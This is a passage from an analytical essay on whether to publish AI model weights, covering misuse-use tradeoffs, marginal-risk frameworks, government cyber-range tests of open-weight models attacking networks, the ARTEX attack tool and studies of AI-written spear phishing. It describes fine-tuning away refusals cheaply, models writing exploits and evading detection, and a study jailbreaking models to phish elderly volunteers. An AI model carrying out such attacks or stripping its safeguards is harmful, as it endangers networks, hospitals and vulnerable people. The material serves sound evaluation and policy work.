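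Maiwald and colleagues estimated that 10,000 steps on a model of 6.9 billion parameters would cost $50, which makes p, the cost per step, half a cent. A defence that raised resistance from 500 steps to 10,000 would be a great advance by the standards of this research, but it would add less than $50 to the attacker's bill. Even if each step cost a thousand times as much on a far larger model, 10,000 steps would cost $50,000, a small part of the budget that OpenAI assumed. Step counts are useful for comparing defences and for judging whether a hospital's ordinary fine-tuning is likely to remove a safeguard by accident, but they are of little use for judging whether a safeguard would withstand a deliberate attack.

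Whether D and S are serious obstacles depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who only wants to remove refusals needs no material on the dangerous subject. Restoring filtered knowledge requires some, and pushing a model beyond what its developer taught it requires more. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets took more expertise than a novice would probably have. Although they worked at one of the richest AI companies, their datasets were fairly small, and they had far more computing power than good data. This suggests that, for biology at least, data and expertise seem to be the real obstacle.

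For hacking, by contrast, the researchers had plenty of practice challenges, but training on them barely helped because the model lacked general competence at long tasks. An attacker cannot easily add that competence by training on specialist data, but may gain it without extra work when a developer publishes a better model.

The barrier in biology also has a weakness, because anyone who gets past it can share the result. OpenAI assumed an attacker who works alone and intends harm. METR describes a case OpenAI excluded, in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for its own legitimate research and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would have paid for the data and the experts, and a novice could download the result for free. To limit what novices can do, a developer would have to set the attacker's budget, B in the earlier definition, at the level of the best-equipped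 group likely to share its work.

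## What makes a misuse a strong candidate for restricted release?

Whether a developer should publish a model depends partly on whether the harm it could enable can be undone, not only on how much it would help an attacker. Suppose one model matches human experts at forging invoices and another matches them at growing viruses. It could be reasonable to publish the invoice model and withhold the virus model, because a bank can often recover stolen money, but nobody can undo an epidemic.

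Anderljung and Hazell (2023) proposed a general way to draw such distinctions in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They define misuse as using AI to cause harm on purpose, which excludes accidents. They admit that people disagree politically about what is harmful, and consider only cases that large parts of society would condemn.

### The misuse chain

Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages, which they call the misuse chain. Someone acquires the capability to do harm and uses it, the misuse causes harm, and other people respond. Society can intervene at every stage.

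The capability stage involves more than AI. Someone with a recipe for a poison still needs the ingredients, and someone with a thousand AI-written political posts still needs accounts that look genuine. Governments can control the ingredients and platforms can check the accounts, whether or not the model is public.

Other measures limit the harm once a misuse is under way. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it. Measures taken after the harm include punishment, compensation and new rules. In 2019 a Harvard student submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a public consultation in Idaho on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Officials took the comments seriously until the student revealed how they were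 written. Partly as a result, the US government's portal for public comments added tests to distinguish people from programs.

Withholding a model's weights restricts misuse at the capability stage. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to intervene later, when people know more. A developer who sees a question about breaking into a network cannot easily tell whether it comes from an attacker or the network's own security team, whereas police investigating a break-in know that one occurred. Most law enforcement therefore punishes crimes instead of preventing people from acquiring the means to commit them. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are among the exceptions, since they restrict development and possession as well as use.

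Keeping a model closed can also make later defences against misuse work better. The developer's records can help the police identify an offender, and marks in the model's images can help social media platforms recognise those images. These measures barely affect honest users.

### When to restrict a capability

Anderljung and Hazell give three conditions for restricting a capability: measures at other stages are not effective enough, the harm is large, and a targeted restriction exists.

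Nuclear weapons are their example of the first condition. Missile defences are unreliable and may provoke conflict, and threatening retaliation to deter an attack is also dangerous, so governments try to limit who has the weapons.

Harm can be large in two senses. Sometimes it outweighs all the good a system does, as with DeepNude, an app that removed the clothes from people in photographs. Losing such an app altogether is a benefit. In other cases the benefits outweigh the harm, but the harm is still grave enough to justify the expense of a careful restriction. Anderljung and Hazell put AI models for drug discovery in this category, because someone could use them to design poisons.

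A developer might restrict a drug discovery model by keeping it on company servers, blocking designs above a certain toxicity, and letting researchers who work on antidotes apply for an exemption. These limits would hardly affect most chemists. A similarly targeted restriction would be much harder to design for a model that writes emails.

The paper's abstract presents the three conditions as joint requirements. In a later summary, *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell write that restrictions are most justified when "some or all" of them hold. The looser version is more plausible. If a misuse could kill millions and nothing else would stop it, even a restriction that also hinders legitimate uses might be justified, and a restriction that doesn't burden honest users needs little justification. The summary lists withholding the weights of high-risk systems as one possible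 restriction.

### Weighing misuse against use

Almost any restriction also hinders some legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and express it as a product:

value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio compares all the harm from misuse with all the benefit from use:

(number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

The targetedness ratio describes how well a safeguard singles out misuse:

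(share of misuses caught / share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses)

Their prose inverts the targetedness ratio, defining it as the percentage loss of use divided by the percentage reduction in harm. They must have intended the formula, because elsewhere they treat a high ratio as a reason for a restriction.

A little algebra gives the break-even point. Let M be the total harm from misuse and U the total value of use. If a safeguard prevents a share a of the harm and destroys a share b of the value, it is worth having when

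a · M > b · U, which is the same as (M / U) · (a / b) > 1

This leaves out the cost of building the safeguard.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose there is one misuse for every 10,000 uses, and each misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a use does good. The value ratio is 1,000 / 10,000, or 0.1. A safeguard that stops 90% of misuse and 1% of use has a targetedness ratio of 90. The product of the two ratios is 9, so the safeguard prevents nine times as much harm as the good it blocks.

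The following example is an inference from Anderljung and Hazell's formula, since they do not calculate what happens when a developer publishes the weights. Suppose determined misusers can remove the safeguard, so it stops only 5% of misuse, while honest users who don't modify the model still lose 1% of their use. The targetedness ratio then falls to 5 and the product to 0.5. If each use is worth one unit, the two cases compare as follows.

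| | Harm prevented | Use lost | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on a closed model | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| Same safeguard on an open-weight model | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |

The second result counts against the safeguard but does not show that the developer should withhold the weights. Withholding also loses some of the model's benefit, because some hospitals and researchers cannot use a hosted model. If that loss were 20% of the total value, or 2,000 units, it would exceed the entire harm of 1,000, and the developer should publish even if withholding would prevent every misuse. But if each misuse did 100,000 times as much harm as a use does good, withholding would be worthwhile if it prevented more than 2% of the harm. On these assumptions, the severity of each misuse matters far more to the decision than the quality of the safeguard.

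Little data exists on how many misuses to expect or how much harm each would do, and Anderljung and Hazell list estimating these numbers as a task for future research. For a catastrophe that has never happened, both numbers are guesses, and if each is wrong by a factor of ten, their product can be wrong by a factor of 100. The formula is more useful for identifying what two people disagree about than for settling the disagreement.

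Evidence about how many misuses occur varies in strength. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) distinguishes between whether a system can help with a misuse, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether people actually use it that way. Observed use is the most direct evidence, but people who misuse AI try to hide it. A lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare, especially for open-weight models, since nobody monitors most of their use.

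### What a model cannot know about its user

Any safeguard inside a model can target misuse only so precisely, and better training may not remove that limit. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described the limit in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, March 2024), arguing that whether an answer is harmful usually depends on circumstances the model cannot access.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing emails, which can read exactly like honest ones. The danger is in the attachment or the linked page, which the model never sees, so it could not reliably refuse to write phishing emails without refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation presents the same problem. They cite research finding that true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading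 context separately.

A safeguard that cannot distinguish misuse from legitimate use stops the same share of both, so its targetedness ratio is 1 and the product in the formula equals the value ratio. Such a safeguard is worth using only if the model does more harm than good overall, in which case it would be better not to have the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They at first made the same exception for sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. They still think refusing to generate any nude images is a reasonable choice for many developers, because it inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

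They conclude that most defences should be placed where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners. Publishing the weights still removes one defence, even if the model's own safeguards do little. They point out that the host of a closed model can review hundreds of requests from one account, sometimes after an attack has revealed what the requests were for. This is much easier than judging a single request in isolation, and it is impossible when people run the model themselves. They add that companies had published little evidence of how well such monitoring works.

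In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) accepts many of these points but objects to ruling out safeguards at any one level, because the best place to intervene varies. Data filtering supports this objection, because a model that never learned advanced virology does not need to screen the people who ask about it. The context argument is therefore weaker for misuses that require rare knowledge than for those that draw on ordinary abilities.

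### What a release adds

Withholding a model prevents harm only if misusers cannot do as well without it. Kapoor and colleagues, whose group included Narayanan, therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what is already available. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this misuse already happens without open models.
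3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could improve the defences.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

By this standard, a model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds no risk, and a model that writes phishing emails adds little if existing filters catch them as reliably as human-written ones.

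In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess seven earlier studies, each covering a different misuse: targeted phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of people who had not consented, and child sexual abuse material. Six had missed at least one step or completed it only in part. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that these six could not show, on their own, that open models had increased the danger, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

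In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues also made two preliminary assessments of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, assuming that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and considerable for sexual images made without consent. They expected such assessments to change as models and defences improved.

They acknowledge that the framework is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of publishing and covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. It can instead estimate how much harm withholding would prevent, a number the misuse-use calculation needs.

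The US government took up the idea in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft advises developers to consider how many malicious people there are, whether a model would make their work cheaper or more frequent, and what physical obstacles they would still face. It also recommends a larger margin of safety for risks that are more severe or less certain.

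Later work has tried to quantify marginal risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes breaking an attack into parts and estimating each part first for attackers without language models, using historical frequencies and past cases, and then for attackers with them. Developers should state the difference in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks (*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

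### Small steps that add up

When developers measure marginal risk against whatever is already available, small increases can compound into a large one. Suppose each developer agrees to publish only models that raise the current risk by no more than 5%. After 20 releases, the risk could be 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times its original level without any developer breaking the rule. If they had all measured against the original level, the second release would have exceeded the limit.

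*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies often do not specify which baseline they use. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each new model can look acceptable even as the total danger becomes unacceptable.

Competition could make the level of accepted risk rise faster. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to judging their risk against that of competitors. They warn that the least careful company could set the standard for the rest. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed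 more passengers.

The companies reply that stricter safeguards achieve little once an equally capable model is available without them. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards in that situation, but only if it confirms that such a model is available, judges that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase, publicly discloses the change, and stays more protective than its rival. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers while others use weaker safeguards, but warns that a moving baseline allows "risk creep".

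The reply is correct in some cases, but it depends on facts a developer may be unable to check. According to Williams and colleagues, releasing another dangerous model leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if misusers already know about the existing one, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by using both. They doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely, because misusers can do more harm by combining models with different strengths.

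Misusers can often switch easily from one downloadable model to another of similar size, so withholding a near-duplicate protects few people. But unlike a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, released weights permanently raise the baseline of what misusers can already do, so each release makes the next one look less dangerous.

A developer can compare a model with current models to estimate what withholding it would achieve, and with a fixed date to see how far the total has risen. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, recommends a similar approach. It would have developers compare each release with existing tools and periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. If the fixed comparison reveals a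 danger that no developer can reduce by acting alone, the remedy has to come from governments, agreements between developers, or better defences.

### The tests for each kind of misuse

The conditions, the formula and the marginal-risk framework overlap a good deal. Together they give six tests of how strongly a misuse counts against publishing a model's weights.

| Test | Question | The case for restriction is stronger when |
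|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm does one successful misuse do? | One success could kill many people or ruin a life |
| Scale | How many people would try it, and how many victims could they reach? | The model makes a rare or laborious misuse common |
| Other defences | Can people stop the misuse or limit the harm later in the chain? | Existing defences are weak and slow to improve |
| Separability | Can a restriction reduce misuse without costing much legitimate use? | Few honest users need the ability, or a hosted service would meet their needs |
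| Marginal risk | How much does publication add to what misusers can already do? | No comparable model or tool is freely available |
| Reversibility | Can anyone repair the harm, or make up for a mistaken release? | The harm is permanent and defenders cannot catch up quickly |

Adding up the answers would be a mistake. Severity and scale multiply, so a small loss inflicted on millions of people can matter as much as a rare disaster. If the marginal risk is close to zero, withholding the model would prevent almost nothing, which can defeat the case for withholding it however severe the misuse is.

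Separability affects both whether to restrict a release and how. A developer who cannot filter out a dangerous ability must either publish it or withhold a generally useful model. Low separability therefore makes hardening less promising and means that withholding the model gives up more beneficial uses.

Publishing weights is irreversible whatever the misuse, but misuses differ in whether victims can recover and whether defenders can adapt. A developer who waits can still publish later, so even a temporary restriction has some value if defenders use the time. The UK AI Security Institute describes the gap between closed and open-weight models in hacking as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A delay is less useful when defenders have little to repair or build in the meantime.

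## How worrying is offensive hacking?

Evaluators can measure hacking more directly than most misuses, because they can build a network of computers, let a model attack it and see how far it gets. They ran many such tests on open-weight models in 2026. The results replace some of the guesswork in release decisions, but they do not settle how dangerous those models are to a real company.

### What the tests measure

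The simplest tests give a model one narrow problem, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave each model 70 of these problems and five attempts at each. AISI estimates that 18 of the problems suit a technical person with little security experience, while 8 require more than ten years in the field.

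An attacker who finds a software flaw still has to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, to take control of a computer. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests this skill on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. A model earns some credit for crashing the software and more as it gains control, up to being able to run any code on the target.

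A cyber range tests whether a model can combine such skills in a long attack. AISI's range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. A run ends when the model finishes or has used 100 million tokens.

Attacking a range is easier than attacking a real network for several reasons. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker has to get first, often by phishing. The designers of The Last Ones also planted a series of weaknesses that leads to the goal. Most importantly, no security staff are defending the network, and an action that would set off an alarm in a real company has no consequences.

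A rough calculation suggests how much an active defender could matter. If each step carries a chance q that somebody notices and stops the attack, the chance of completing n steps is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If defenders independently have a 5% chance of noticing each step of a 23-step attack, the attacker has a 31% chance of finishing unnoticed. If the chance of noticing each step is 10%, that falls to 9%. These detection rates are invented, and some steps are much easier to notice than others. But a model that succeeds in every run on an undefended test network might still fail in most of its attacks on a network with alert staff.

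Avoiding detection also seems to be a relative weakness of current models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that this closed OpenAI model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, one point more than its predecessor. The model also failed to break into fully hardened targets. However, most organisations are not fully hardened, and many have nobody watching the network at night.

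### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. It looked for the older closed models that each open-weight model matched. On the narrow problems, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

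AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long task. AISI did not try to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A shorter gap in months does not necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability. AISI also estimates how long a hacking task models can complete on their own with 80% reliability. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the institute's estimate of the time this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. If open-weight models trail by g months and the length doubles every d months, closed models can handle tasks about

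2^(g/d)

times as long. With the 2025 figures, that ratio is between 1.7 and 2.4. With the newer ones, it is between 1.8 and 2.8. Open-weight models got closer in time, but closed models were improving so fast that the difference in ability may have stayed the same or grown.

The next important open-weight model was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. AISI tested it together with CAISI, its American counterpart. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The difference was sharper at the top of the scale. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*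 (2026).

The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters may explain this weakness. Developers often train a model partly on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation. The filters block advanced hacking requests, so anyone who distilled Anthropic's Claude models would have collected few examples of exploit writing. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of this skill to open ones. But this remains a hypothesis, and a developer can also train the skill directly.

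Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot AI's next model, whose weights had come out in November, with a closed Anthropic model from June. The tests used three new ranges with stronger protections, which Faisal (2026) describes in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with standard precautions, including antivirus software on every machine. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network with no password, but the designers left a vulnerable website for it to attack. The hardest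 range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and a security review had found no known way in.

The table shows the main range results of 2026 for open-weight models.

| Range | Open-weight model | Closed models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | GLM-5.2: step 11 on average | Leading US models: step 28.5 on average |
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | Kimi K3: step 17 on average, 1 full attack in 10 | The two best: 6 and 7 full attacks in 10 |
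| Doing Life (23 steps) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: step 20 on average, 3 full attacks in 10 | Claude Mythos 5: step 19 on average, 2 in 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced (23 steps) | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 full attack in 10 | Claude Mythos 5: none in 10, step 21 at best |
| Zero Energy | Kimi K3.1 Pro: none in 12 | Claude Mythos 5: none in 12 |

We can't tell which model is better from three successes against two in ten attempts, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results support AISI's more cautious claim that the two models are comparable, since their average progress was also nearly the same. AISI did not test exploit writing this time, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may still be behind in the skill where Kimi K3 was weakest.

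The newer model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the improvements as gains in areas including coding, 3D creation and financial research. The two Kimi models were tested on different cyber ranges, so we can't tell exactly how much the extra training improved hacking ability. But the result fits Wallace and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because it handled long tasks poorly. Training a model to finish long programming tasks may unintentionally make it better at hacking.

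Closed models had meanwhile improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models beat the hardest range in every completed run, using routes the institute had not planned. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

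GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can no longer distinguish the best models. The model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That suggests the original scores overstate how well models would do against up-to-date software.

AISI judges that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held, since Kimi K3.1 Pro came about four and a half months after Claude Mythos 5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) cites a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027. If so, anyone could download a model that can break into a network like Zero Energy.

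### Cheap attacks and absent refusals

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. In AISI's July tests, a full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow problems that DeepSeek V4-Pro and the closed model it matched both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per problem and the closed model cost $12.50.

Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed attempts cost the same, the total spent per success was about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. If a real defender stopped nine in ten of the attacks that would have worked on Doing Life, the cost per success would rise to about $1,400, which a ransomware gang could easily afford. An active defender is therefore better protection against someone who wants to break into one particular company than against someone who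 will accept any victim.

Refusals did little to hinder any of this. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. AISI tested an unmodified Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot AI's service, but tested Claude Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. An attacker who fine-tuned the downloaded model or gave it better tools might get further than AISI did.

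### Open-weight models in real attacks

The main evidence of real use concerns ARTEX, a hacking program that a Chinese security engineer published in 2026, saying it was for authorised testing. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the user connects one and states a goal in ordinary language, and the program directs the model through the stages of an attack. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warned in November that various attackers had used it since at least August, and that some had gone from choosing a target to having privileged access in less than three hours. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that both criminals and governments were using it.

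The FBI attributes two large campaigns to the program. In one, thieves took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service. According to the FBI's alert, this enabled access to more than 2,250 further organisations, but a version reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins, so attackers may have entered far fewer.

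The link to open-weight models is weaker than the link to ARTEX. The FBI says that Chinese models were the most common in the installations attackers controlled, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable and cheap and had few visible safeguards. DeepSeek publishes the weights of these models but also sells access to them. ARTEX can connect to outside services, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so some attackers may have been paying DeepSeek for access instead of running a downloaded copy. DeepSeek could in principle have monitored and banned those attackers, as the developer of a closed model could.

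There is thus good evidence that attackers often used open-weight models, but it is much less clear how often they needed the weights to be public. DeepSeek was common across installations, but this does not show which model was used in any particular theft.

The scale is uncertain too. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarizes a second FBI notice from December, reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, but some of these belong to researchers and legitimate testers. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. A string of outages hit American banks, airports and Microsoft services in the week around the November alert, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that no evidence has connected them to the program.

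The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, but it kept spreading. Of the 8,427 control panels, 7,596 first appeared after that date. A published model would spread in much the same way, although the largest models need far more expensive hardware than ARTEX does.

The NCSC's findings support both sides of the argument. In Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the agency reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers provide unauthorised access to hosted models, so the agency does not blame open weights alone. The programs were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working by hand, but the agency found that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, that their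 activity was noisy and easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

Epoch AI notes that some sceptics point to GPT-5.5, which matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence about open-weight models, because GPT-5.5 is closed and its developer could watch for misuse. The attacks since August have been numerous and serious but not catastrophic, about what one would expect from models that can exploit neglected networks but not well-secured ones.

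### Does openness help defenders more?

Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out of a model because defenders need it too. For example, security teams often write exploits to prove that a flaw matters. Publishing a capable model therefore also helps people who repair software.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that this benefit outweighs the danger. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach that involved OpenAI's models. According to The Next Web, he believes a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions more. Companies are also publishing models made for defence, such as Cisco's Antares, which looks for flaws in code.

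AI has already sped up repairs. In Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026), the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on many of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Defence has an advantage of scale in this respect, because every user can install the same fix, while an attacker has to break into each network separately.

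Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2, calls Delangue's argument overstated. He says hospitals cannot adapt within a week the way ransomware gangs can. Even if a model finds a flaw in an afternoon, the flaw may be in a scanner whose software only the manufacturer can update, or in a system the hospital cannot switch off while patients need it.

The NCSC's David Chismon similarly warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Automated defences are not mature enough to rely on. When an attacker's model makes a mistake, usually only one attempt fails, but a defender's model that shuts down the wrong machine could stop a hospital from working.

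Delangue's argument applies best to organisations with skilled staff and control over their own software, such as Hugging Face, while Papadatos's applies best to those that have to wait for others to supply fixes or lack the staff to install them. Both kinds of organisation would benefit if defenders had a better model than attackers for a time, because developers could then fix flaws in their software before most attackers could find them.

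The gap between closed and open-weight models provides such a period, but it is short. Suppose a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable equipment after closed models first become able to exploit it, and open-weight models can do so four to seven months after closed ones. The hospital is then exposed for five to eight months to anyone who downloads one of these open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools when they estimated that the marginal risk was low. Defenders still have that access, but organisations like this hospital cannot make full use of it in time.

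Hugging Face's experience is also weak evidence for publishing the most capable models. An open-weight model was useful in one emergency, but a hosted model with special access for security teams might have been just as useful. The case for openness is stronger for defenders who cannot get such access, perhaps because of their country or their budget. A developer that restricts a model can reduce this problem by giving more defenders access, though it would have to check who they are.

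### Which hacking abilities justify restriction?

Hacking ranges from reviewing a company's code to breaking into its network unaided, so a single judgement about all of it would be misleading. The table applies the six tests from the previous section to these two extremes.

| Test | Routine help with security work | Autonomous attack on protected networks, and exploits for unknown flaws |
|---|---|---|
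| Severity | Usually limited, because a person must still do much of the work | Potentially very large, since one compromised supplier can expose thousands of organisations |
| Scale | Many people use it, mostly honestly | One person can run many attacks at once |
| Other defences | Ordinary precautions stop most misuse | Ordinary precautions may fail, and nobody has published a test against alert defenders |
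| Separability | Almost none, since the work is the same for both sides | Poor within the model, but a hosted service could meet many defenders' needs |
| Marginal risk | Close to zero, given the models already available | High when no open-weight model can do as much |
| Reversibility | Victims can often recover | Victims can restore many systems but cannot take back stolen data |

The ability to help with routine security work is not a good reason to withhold a model. Many published models already explain known flaws, review code and run standard security checks, so withholding one more would mainly inconvenience defenders.

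The case for restriction is strong when a model can attack protected networks on its own or write working exploits for flaws that nobody has repaired. OpenAI draws a similar line in its safety framework, where a model counts as "Critical" if, without human help, it can write exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. Before GPT-6 Astra's launch, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. No open-weight model is known to have reached it, so withholding the first one that does would still prevent some harm.

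Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to judge. It can sometimes take over a small network with standard precautions, and many real companies have no better protection, but it failed completely against Zero Energy. When Moonshot AI published the weights, AISI had seen no other open-weight model this capable, so the marginal risk was probably substantial. Delaying the release would have been reasonable, although the evidence for doing so is weaker than for a model at the level of GPT-6 Astra. Now that the weights are out, withholding a similar model would achieve much less.

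Withholding such a model also deprives honest users of an excellent programming tool, which favours a temporary restriction over a permanent one. The length of the delay should depend on how long defenders need to make repairs, which is months for organisations like the hospital. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, which would have shortened the hospital's exposure by only that much.

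## How worrying are phishing, fraud and propaganda?

An attacker who wants to enter a company's network often begins by deceiving an employee. A phishing message, usually an email, tricks someone into opening a link, revealing a password or sending money. Most phishing emails are the same for every recipient. In spear phishing, the attacker uses details of a particular person's life or work to make the message believable. Fraudsters use the same technique to steal money without breaking into any system.

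Anderljung and Hazell divide spear phishing into choosing a valuable target, researching that person, and writing a message that seems to come from someone they trust. If the target replies, the attacker also has to keep the conversation going. People began automating this work before chatbots existed. In 2018, researchers built a system that sent each recipient a tailored phishing tweet. In a small experiment, it was much faster than a person and persuaded a similar share of recipients to click.

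Language models extended this to whole emails. For *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023), Hazell used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write phishing emails addressed to more than 600 members of the British Parliament, at a cost of a few cents per email. Hazell never sent the emails, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would fall for them.

### Trials with real recipients

Later trials measured how many people clicked. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails by GPT-4 with emails that people wrote using an expert method for designing deceptive messages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested a tool that both researched its targets and wrote to them. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports that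 the tool's profiles were accurate in 88% of cases.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California.

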